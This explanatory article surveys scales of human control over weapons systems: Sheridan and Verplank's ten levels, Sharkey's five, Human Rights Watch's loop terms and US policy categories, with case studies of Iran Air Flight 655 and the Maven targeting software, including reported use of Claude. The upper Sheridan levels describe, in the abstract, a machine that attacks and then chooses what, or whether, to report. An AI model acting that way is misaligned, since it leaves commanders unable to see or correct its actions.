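# Levels of Human Control over Weapons Systems, from Human Decision to Full Machine Autonomy

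## What a scale of control measures

A scale of human control ranks weapons by how much of an attack they leave to a person. At one end, a soldier finds a target, chooses it and fires. At the other end, a weapon does all of this by itself after launch, and no one has to approve the strike or even know about it. Some weapons in between propose a target and wait for a person's approval, while others fire unless a person stops them in time.

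Weapons that pick their own targets have been in service since at least 1980, when the US Navy introduced the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. More than twenty other states have since adopted it, according to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places. This makes it more urgent to specify exactly what a person still controls.

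### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that turns up unexpectedly into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. (The service released a revision of the publication on 1 May 2026, with 50 revised definitions and added requirements on civilian harm, as the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports. The six steps here come from the earlier edition.)

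*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timeline of a strike on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m., someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course to strike at 2:48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Roughly four fifths of the hour passed before the aircraft turned.

The table uses plainer names for the steps. It also splits the Air Force's "target" step into selecting and deciding, because a machine can select while a person decides.

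| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Sensors detect something that might be a target | Set priorities and direct the search |
| Identify | Further sensing confirms what the object is and where it is | Judge whether it is hostile, friendly or neutral |
| Track | Sensors follow the object; if they lose it, the search starts again | Move sensors from other tasks to keep it in view |
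| Select | A person or a machine picks this object as the one to attack | Check it against the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon |
| Decide | Someone with the authority approves the attack | Approve, refuse or wait |
| Engage | The weapon applies force | Confirm that the target is hostile, then fire or abort |
| Assess | Sensors examine the result | Judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it |

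Real attacks are less orderly than this. The U.S. Air Force allows for steps that run in parallel, and notes that when an armed drone detects a target itself, finding and identifying can happen almost at once and approval can be quick. Software already does some of the work at every stage. Most of this software is in decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but do not fire. Sari found no existing system that automates the whole selection process, and thinks a weapon in flight is unlikely to do so soon because it has far less computing power and intelligence data than a headquarters.

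### The critical functions

The two most important steps are selecting a target and engaging it (using force against it). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, named these the "critical functions". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) drew on experience with existing weapons to examine where to limit autonomy in these functions. The term separates automation that raises legal and ethical concern from automation that does not. Modern weapons also navigate, manage their sensors and check themselves for faults, and few people object to a missile that steers itself.

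"Select" has been much harder to apply than "engage" because selection is a gradual narrowing rather than a single act. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target), is an example. Before launch, people choose the area and load a library of hostile radar signals. The drone then searches for radars, compares each signal it detects with the library and dives on a match without further human approval. Selection is therefore divided, since people choose the category of target and the drone chooses the particular radar.

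Sari concludes that selection is therefore never fully automatic, even in a weapon that everyone would call autonomous, and that a definition should consider how the operator and the system divide the work. The chair of the intergovernmental talks on these weapons in Geneva drew a similar line in 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair counted a particular formation identified by military personnel as a target that people chose, but not a class of targets within which the system determines what to attack. So a machine that "selects" on a scale of control picks the individual object, usually by matching sensor readings against a pattern that people wrote.

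### Who decides, and when

At least three people shape what a weapon does, and they act at very different times.

Designers make the first decisions, often years before any attack. They choose the sensors and write the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as the shape, heat and speed of a type of armoured vehicle. They also decide whether a person will be able to call off the weapon after launch.

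The commander who authorises the mission decides what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Commanders can delegate the authority to engage or keep it at a high level. For strikes planned in advance, the U.S. Air Force gives the crews flying the mission that authority. For targets that appear without warning, it recommends giving the authority to whichever control post has the best information about the situation. For some sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander may hold it.

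The operator at the console is the last person to act, and has the most recent information but the least time. Depending on the weapon, the operator chooses the target, approves the machine's choice, watches for mistakes, or has no further role.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts control measures into limits on the weapon's parameters, limits on the environment of use, and human supervision. These roughly match the roles of designer, commander and operator. A scale that covers only the operator's control leaves out the limits the designer and the commander have already set. Whether such early decisions can replace later ones is open to dispute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks asked states in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control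 or oversight while the weapon selects and engages, or whether people can sometimes exercise their judgement beforehand.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for the human role describe a person's place in a "loop", the cycle from detecting a target to striking it. The person can be "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these three phrases to categories in US policy.

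A person is in the loop when nothing happens until that person acts. For example, an operator picks out an enemy tank and fires a guided missile, which then finds its own way to the tank. Such "fire and forget" weapons count as in the loop because the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on the weapon's technical sophistication.

A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, which detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile without waiting for a command, while a sailor supervises. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that most weapons able to acquire and engage targets by themselves were such defensive systems, meant to fire on their own only when an attack leaves people too little time to respond.

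When humans are "out of the loop", the weapon attacks without their approval and a supervisor cannot stop it. A Harpy searching for radars after launch is an example. The term describes only the period after activation. People still decide to launch the Harpy, and they set its area, flying time and category of target in advance.

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are easy to remember but coarse. An officer who studies a machine's list of ten targets and picks one is in the loop, and so is an officer who presses "approve" on the only target the machine offers. Numbered scales, such as the five levels of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, put these two cases at different levels.

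### Why the law calls for judgement about a particular attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets them out.

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
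- Proportionality: they must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

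None of the three can be settled once for a whole class of objects, because the facts change from hour to hour. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands has surrendered, but the movement may look to a sensor like that of a soldier about to shoulder a weapon. Proportionality also changes, because the expected harm depends on who is near the target at that moment, and the military value of destroying it depends on how the battle is going.

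When a weapon selects its own targets, the user activates it without knowing which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, and that this is feasible only under tight limits. If a commander activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, even if using the same weapon in an empty desert would be lawful.

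Sari disputes part of this and argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can discharge it completely at activation, when that object is still unknown. On this reading, a supervising human or the machine must do some of the verification after launch, when the weapon finds its target. The disagreement matters for any scale of control because, if judgement at launch is enough, a tightly confined weapon with no supervisor may satisfy the law without this later check.

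The United States, by contrast, has argued that automation can help attackers comply with the law of war. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it said that automated identification and engagement can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That is plausible where the task is to recognise a tank or a missile. Automation helps much less with proportionality, where the hard part is weighing lives against military advantage.

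### From "how autonomous?" to "how much control?"

Much of the early debate about these weapons was over the word "autonomous", which is usually contrasted with "automated". An automated machine carries out a fixed set of actions in a setting that its designers know well, while an autonomous one operates in a more open setting by responding to what its sensors detect. Boulanin and Verbruggen define autonomy in general terms as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with the environment.

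The distinction is not sharp, and people who know the same weapon well classify it differently. Sari recounts that the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller specifies, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. The ICRC counts close-in guns of this type among existing autonomous weapons. It also counts landmines, as rudimentary ones, because a mine goes off without anyone choosing the victim. Sari leaves mines out because a mine typically only reacts and does not compare possible targets. A state that expects new rules on autonomous weapons has a strong interest in whether the definition covers weapons it already owns.

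From 2013 the British organisation Article 36 promoted the phrase "meaningful human control", which focuses on what people must control, however the machine works internally. Article 36 (2016) proposed defining the weapons of concern as those that have elements of autonomy and lack the necessary human control. It listed the key elements of control as predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) attribute part of the phrase's success to its avoidance of the dispute over autonomy and automation. They add that its ambiguity helps start discussion but leaves open what makes control "meaningful".

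That ambiguity remains. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate" human judgement and denies that one fixed level can suit every weapon and situation. Still, the newer question is easier to investigate than whether a gun "reasons", because anyone with access to the weapon and its orders can find out who picked the target, what that person knew and whether anyone could have stopped the shot.

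In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) give three reasons for keeping a person involved. The person can act as a fail-safe when the weapon malfunctions, can bear responsibility for an unlawful attack, and can ensure that a moral agent rather than a device makes decisions about people's lives. Two questions underlie these reasons, and people bring both to a scale of control. The first is what the human does, at which step, and with how much time to refuse. The second is who is responsible if the weapon hits a bus full of civilians instead of a troop carrier.

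## The main scales and how they line up

Schemes for ranking human control over weapons divide the range into ten, five or three steps. The boundaries fall in different places, so the same weapon can be unacceptable under one scheme and unremarkable under another.

### Ten levels for undersea robots

The most influential scale comes from research on underwater vehicles, not weapons. It appears in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control these vehicles, including their sensors and mechanical arms, to find and recover objects. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not. In 1951, Paul Fitts had published a list of what people and machines each do better, crediting people with judgement and improvisation,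 and machines with quick responses and smooth, precise force. Such a list assigns each task to either people or machines, whereas a scale of levels can describe how they share a single decision.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, reproduce the original ten levels. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
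2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer helps to work out the options and recommends one, which the person is free to ignore.
4. The computer chooses an action, and the person does it or does not.
5. The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer chooses an action and tells the person with plenty of time left to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
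8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person what it did only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and if it does, whether to tell the person.

Suppose the job is to take a nut off a bolt on the seabed. At level 4 the computer picks out the nut, and the operator turns it or leaves it alone. At level 5 the computer turns the nut if the operator presses a key. At level 6 the computer turns it unless the operator objects.

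Later writers often quote a revised wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, in a paper that also proposed rating each stage of a task separately. As *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives it, the computer at level 10 "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human". In the 1978 text, the computer may still report to the person, but it explicitly judges whether the job should be done, which the later version leaves implicit. A weapon at the original level 9 would carry out an attack that someone wanted and choose what to report. At level 10 it would also decide whether to attack at all, and it is hard to see why any armed force would want that.

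Level 1, the bottom of the scale, changed too. In the 1978 wording, the person hands a finished plan to the computer. This fits a guided missile flying to a target someone has chosen. In the 2000 wording, the computer offers no help and the person makes every decision and takes every action, which fits a rifle better.

PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an article in an online encyclopedia for oil and gas engineers, lists another revision with only eight levels. At level 7, the computer still acts and then reports, but a single level 8, where the computer does everything autonomously, replaces the original levels 8 to 10.

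Sheridan and Verplank did not intend their levels as guidance for designers, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected. The scale spread anyway, and the US Army has used it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* finds the same trade-off between human control and automation in the six levels that American automotive engineers adopted for self-driving cars. An interview study, *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, used the ten levels to sort what workers in manufacturing and care wanted. Some care workers wanted level 1, at which a robot does nothing until ordered. Tsamados and colleagues report that the scale has lost relevance even for its original authors, because there is no proper guidance on applying it in different settings.

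### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who campaign for limits on robotic weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he adapts research on supervising machines to the decision to attack and judges each level of human control.

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Sharkey calls this the ideal.
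2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which of them to attack. This could be acceptable, if the person really deliberates.
3. A program selects one target and a person must approve the attack. This is unacceptable.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. This is unacceptable.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack without any human involvement. This is unacceptable.

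The verdicts on levels 2 to 4 rest on psychology. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it and leaves people reasoning automatically. Automatic reasoning is good enough for riding a bicycle but bad for judging targets, because people using it suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour whatever suggestion is already in front of them, and don't consider what evidence is missing. In Sharkey's example of missing evidence, a man firing a rifle may look like a hostile fighter until someone glances around and sees the wolf hunting his goats.

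At level 2, Sharkey worries most about ranked lists, because a hurried operator tends to take whatever is at the top. Level 3 gives the operator a single suggestion, and Sharkey cites experimental evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. Level 4 adds a deadline and makes attack the default, which Sharkey considers contrary to the presumptions that protect civilians under international humanitarian law.

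Sharkey offers no psychological argument against level 5, since there is no operator whose reasoning could fail. The guidelines reject it only because the weapon is autonomous in its critical functions. A reader who does not already object to such weapons would need further legal or ethical reasons.

Sharkey also sets out five conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

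- have full awareness of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm is likely;
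- have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

These conditions closely follow Sharkey's own description of level 1, so level 1 is the ideal partly by definition. They are also so demanding that many attacks in which people make every decision would fail at least one of them. Soldiers in combat rarely have full awareness of the situation, and nobody can call back an ordinary artillery shell, even though a person chose where to aim it.

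None of the five conditions depends on who proposed the target. An operator at level 3, approving a machine's only suggestion, could plausibly meet them all with half an hour and a second camera, while an operator at level 2 with ten seconds to choose from a list of thirty targets could not. So the case against level 3 depends on how people behave when a machine gives them only one suggestion, and experiments can strengthen or weaken that case.

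### One truck at five levels

A drone patrolling a road near a front line might detect several people loading long, thin objects into the back of a truck beside a barn. The objects could be rifles or rakes. Sharkey uses this confusion to show how quickly people invent a story about what they see.

At level 1 the drone supplies only pictures. The operator follows the truck, zooms in on its load, asks a nearby unit whether anyone still farms there, and checks for houses along the road. If the operator and the commander conclude that the truck is a military target and that the likely harm to civilians is not excessive, they choose a moment and fire. If the truck pulls up next to a bus before then, they wait or call off the attack.

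At level 2, software searches the footage of the whole road and lists four vehicles, including the truck, as possible targets. The operator can study all four and choose one or none. But the operator now sees the truck labeled as a possible target, and may never look at the vehicles the software left out. If the list also ranks the truck first with a score of 92%, the operator has to weigh that score against what the picture shows.

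At level 3, the screen shows only the truck, outlined in red, and a button to approve the attack. The operator has no other targets to compare it with. The operator can still zoom in on the load, if the system provides the time and the pictures, but can only decide yes or no. If the operator doesn't answer, the system doesn't attack and the truck drives away.

At level 4, the same red outline appears with a fifteen-second countdown, and the drone fires if the operator doesn't respond. Studying the load uses up the time left to stop the attack. If the operator is looking at another screen, the drone fires just as it would if they had agreed to the attack.

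At level 5 the drone compares the truck's shape and heat with its target profile, finds a match and fires without anyone checking what the truck is carrying. People made their last decisions before launch, when they chose the area, the flying time and the kind of vehicle to attack.

At levels 1 to 3, an operator who cannot tell rifles from rakes can leave the truck unharmed by doing nothing. At level 4, the weapon destroys the truck if the operator does nothing, and at level 5 no operator has a chance to intervene.

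### Three kinds of weapon, and three US categories

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts unmanned weapons more coarsely, into in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop groups. In-the-loop weapons need a human command, and on-the-loop weapons have an operator who can override them. In a later review of US policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) described out-of-the-loop weapons as working without any human input or interaction. Boulanin and Verbruggen used this typology in their survey of existing weapons. In the truck example, levels 1 to 3 are in the loop, level 4 is on the loop and level 5 is out of the loop.

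Human Rights Watch campaigns against what it calls "fully autonomous weapons". The term covers out-of-the-loop weapons, as well as weapons whose human supervision is so limited that the supervisor is effectively out of the loop. If the countdown for the truck lasted one second instead of fifteen, the drone would probably count as fully autonomous in this sense, even if its supervisor officially had a veto.

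The US categories come from a Department of Defense policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). They help determine which weapons need extra approval from senior officials.

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
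- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

The US category of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised ones, so the Phalanx counts as autonomous even when a sailor supervises it. Human Rights Watch would call it fully autonomous only if the sailor's supervision were too limited to count. People can therefore agree on how the gun works and still disagree about whether it is "autonomous".

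Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the chosen targets, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles also qualify if they rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, finds only what the operator selected.

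The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how specific the operator's choice is. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. Similarly, an operator who tells a drone to attack a particular truck or convoy is using it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone is autonomous if it can accept an order to attack any truck of a given model it finds before noon, and then choose among them.

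The US directive does not apply to unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually (by wire or laser, for example) or mines. The first two are often used in level 1 attacks, while mines are at the opposite end of the scale.

### The scales side by side

The table matches the schemes by what a person does before and after the weapon uses force. The match is approximate, and for the bottom four rows it holds only if nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

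| What happens | Sheridan and Verplank | Sharkey | Human Rights Watch | US policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person chooses the target; the machine at most carries out the attack | 1 | 1 (ideal) | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive |
| The machine lists targets and a person chooses | 2 | 2 (possibly acceptable) | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| The machine lists targets and recommends one | 3 | 2 (possibly acceptable, but riskier) | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
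| The machine picks one target and a person carries out the attack or does not | 4 | 3 (unacceptable) | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| The machine picks one target and attacks if a person approves | 5 | 3 (unacceptable) | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| The machine picks a target and attacks unless a person stops it | 6 | 4 (unacceptable) | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The machine attacks, then reports | 7 | 5 (unacceptable) | Out of the loop | Autonomous |
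| The machine attacks and reports only if asked | 8 | 5 (unacceptable) | Out of the loop | Autonomous |
| The machine attacks and decides what to report | 9 | 5 (unacceptable) | Out of the loop | Autonomous |
| The machine decides whether to attack and whether to report | 10 | 5 (unacceptable) | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

Sharkey holds that level 2 might be acceptable but level 3 is not. Human Rights Watch and the US directive group levels 1 to 3 together and draw their first dividing line where the weapon can attack without a person's approval. An official who promises to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean level 1, which is Sharkey's ideal, or level 3, which Sharkey rejects.

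Part of this disagreement is hard to see because Sharkey and the directive use "select" differently. When a drone outlines one truck and waits for approval, Sharkey says the program has selected the target. Under the directive, the drone has only cued a potential target, and the operator selects it by approving. Whether the operator has really selected anything depends on how closely they looked, which neither definition measures.

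The veto also differs between the schemes. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 gives the person "plenty of time" to use it, while Sharkey's level 4 gives only a restricted time. If the operator had twenty minutes to stop the attack on the truck, much of Sharkey's objection about pressure would no longer apply, although the attack would still go ahead by default. The US definition is looser because it requires that operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but not that they can prevent the first shot. A gun that opens fire by itself and stops when a supervisor presses a switch is operator-supervised in US terms. On Sharkey's scale it fits level 5 better than level 4, because nobody could veto the opening burst.

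Sharkey's levels also describe how a single attack is controlled, whereas the US categories describe equipment. A drone that can either wait for approval or attack by itself could operate at level 3 in one attack and level 5 in the next. Under the directive, it is always an autonomous weapon system because it can select and engage targets without an operator, even if its crew never uses that mode.

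Sharkey's scale loses the most detail at the top, where its level 5 covers four of Sheridan and Verplank's levels. Suppose the drone has destroyed the truck, which turns out to have been carrying rakes. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, the drone sends back the time, the place and the pictures. The commander can see the mistake, recall the drone before it finds another farm truck, and send help to any survivors. At level 8, the drone has the same record, but someone has to know to ask for it. At level 9, it might report "vehicle destroyed" and leave out the pictures. At level 10, it might not report the strike at all, and the commander might first hear of it from the villagers.

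None of these reports would have saved the people at the barn, so it is fair to ignore them when asking who controlled the decision to attack. But Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, also wanted the classification to make command more transparent and to help allocate responsibility, and the four levels differ greatly for those purposes. A commander who received the pictures and sent the drone out again the next day bears much more responsibility than one whose drone never reported the strike.

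## The human decides, alone or from a machine's list

At level 1, a person studies the target and decides whether to attack. Sharkey's conditions for this level are a view of the target area, time, active involvement and a way to abort. In a modern command post, all of these depend on equipment and colleagues. A ship's captain usually sees an aircraft as a symbol on a screen and learns its height and identity from sailors reading other screens, so a captain with complete authority over an attack can still be badly wrong about the target.

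### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which *H-020-1*, a US Navy history of the incident (Cox, 2018), describes as by far the most sophisticated radar and anti-aircraft missile system of its day. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used.

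Investigators reconstructed the next few minutes from the ship's data tapes. The table is based on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the radar recorded | What the crew did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | Began to track it |
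| 06:50 | The aircraft 40 miles away | Reported an Iranian F-14 fighter after picking up a brief military identification signal |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Kept sending radio warnings while the captain held fire |
| 06:53 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | Told the captain that the aircraft was descending; the captain decided to fire |
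| 06:54 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Launched two missiles |

The radar tracked the airliner accurately, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The problem was how the information reached the crew. Four large screens showed the captain, William Rogers, each aircraft's position and speed, but they could not show its altitude live. To find out whether the airliner was climbing or diving, someone had to read the figures on a smaller console.

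The crew believed they were tracking an F-14. The military signal that led them to think so probably came from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had set the receiver to listen at the airfield's distance, and the setting stayed there as the airliner flew away. A sailor then checked the published flight schedule but missed the flight. Cox writes that this was partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the plane was late.

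In the half-minute before Rogers decided, another operator reported that the aircraft was diving, although that operator's own console showed a steady climb. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the nearest console. This officer later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues with a reliable record.

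Accounts differ on where the false report came from. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the investigation and favoured a psychological explanation, that people under stress who are sure an attack is coming may reject data that doesn't fit. According to Cox, the computer had reassigned a track number that Rogers used for the airliner, so when he asked about that number, the crew truthfully described a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. Both could be right, because a reused number would explain how the mistake began but not why nobody checked it against the console.

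Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but was mostly occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Crist judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, and thought the report that the aircraft was diving may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was, because the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered any warnings.

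A second American warship, the USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft. Its commander, David Carlson, saw a gradual climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes had better information, and he did not pass on his conclusion.

Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's mistake. He said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted. The Pentagon disciplined nobody. It planned to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

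Sharkey could fairly reply that the Vincennes attack falls short of level 1, since Rogers had neither an accurate picture nor enough time. But the attack would still satisfy a policy that promised only that "a human decides", because no machine proposed the target or recommended firing.

### How software makes a target list

Rogers's crew misread one aircraft, while the staff of an air campaign have to consider thousands of possible targets and have far more data than they can read. At level 2, software reduces this data to a list of possible targets.

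The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, when drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project early on but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes most of the process:

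1. Collection: satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents feed the system. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The chief technology officer of a commercial satellite company has estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.
2. Fusion: the software combines these sources on one map. Before this, according to Project Maven's founding director, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it.
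3. Detection: computer-vision models search the images for objects they have learned to recognise, and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels.
4. Ranking: commanders can ask for one kind of target, such as missile batteries, and rank the results by strategic importance, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out each strike.
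5. Presentation: the user picks a target on the map, compares the ways to strike it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him as saying "Left click, right click, left click" and "magically, it becomes a detection."

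More people are involved than the demonstration suggests. Central Command's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, along with "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, according to the news site Hvylya. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes, and planners write orders for the units that will carry them out. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

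### Where the software shapes the choice

A person choosing from a machine's list can reject a bad entry but cannot choose a target that the list omits. A target may be missing because no sensor covered the area, because the model never learned to recognise that kind of object, or because its score fell below the threshold for display. The list can also leave out a fact about a target that does appear on it. This is more dangerous for civilians than a missing target, because the missing fact may be the reason not to attack.

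The order of the list also affects which targets an officer attacks. If the software sorts by strategic importance, an enemy headquarters comes near the top, even if the newest evidence about it is five years old. If it sorts by the age of the evidence, the headquarters comes near the bottom. Neither order is wrong, but an officer in a hurry who starts at the top will attack different places depending on which one the software uses.

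Confidence scores are easy to misread. When a vision model labels a vehicle a truck with 92% confidence, the score reflects how strongly the image resembles the trucks in its training data, not whether the truck is carrying soldiers or has children beside it. Entries from an old database may have no such score, yet look just as reliable on the same map.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest known use of Maven so far. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. In his memo, he promised stable funding, rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield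 Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command was already using the software. A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

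These figures count everything US forces struck. They do not show how many of the targets Maven found or how long anyone spent on each one. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, and they may have studied some targets long before the war.

News organisations also disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used. The Washington Post (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*) reported that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Even by the Times's account, an officer who investigates only the points that software has flagged is still working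 from a machine's list.

### What the military gains, and what the list may decide

Commanders value the speed most. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, so leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as adding that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Stanley also argued that Maven spares analysts from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day, which makes them tired and causes them to miss things.

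There is strong evidence that software speeds up targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The evidence that it reduces mistakes is much weaker, because none of these figures includes wrongful strikes. Software could plausibly prevent some errors. For example, a program might have saved Flight 655 by detecting that the aircraft was climbing when the ship's crew said it was diving. But a staff that works ten times faster can either check each target more carefully or attack ten times as many, and judging by the figures from Iran, much of the gain seems to have gone into attacking more.

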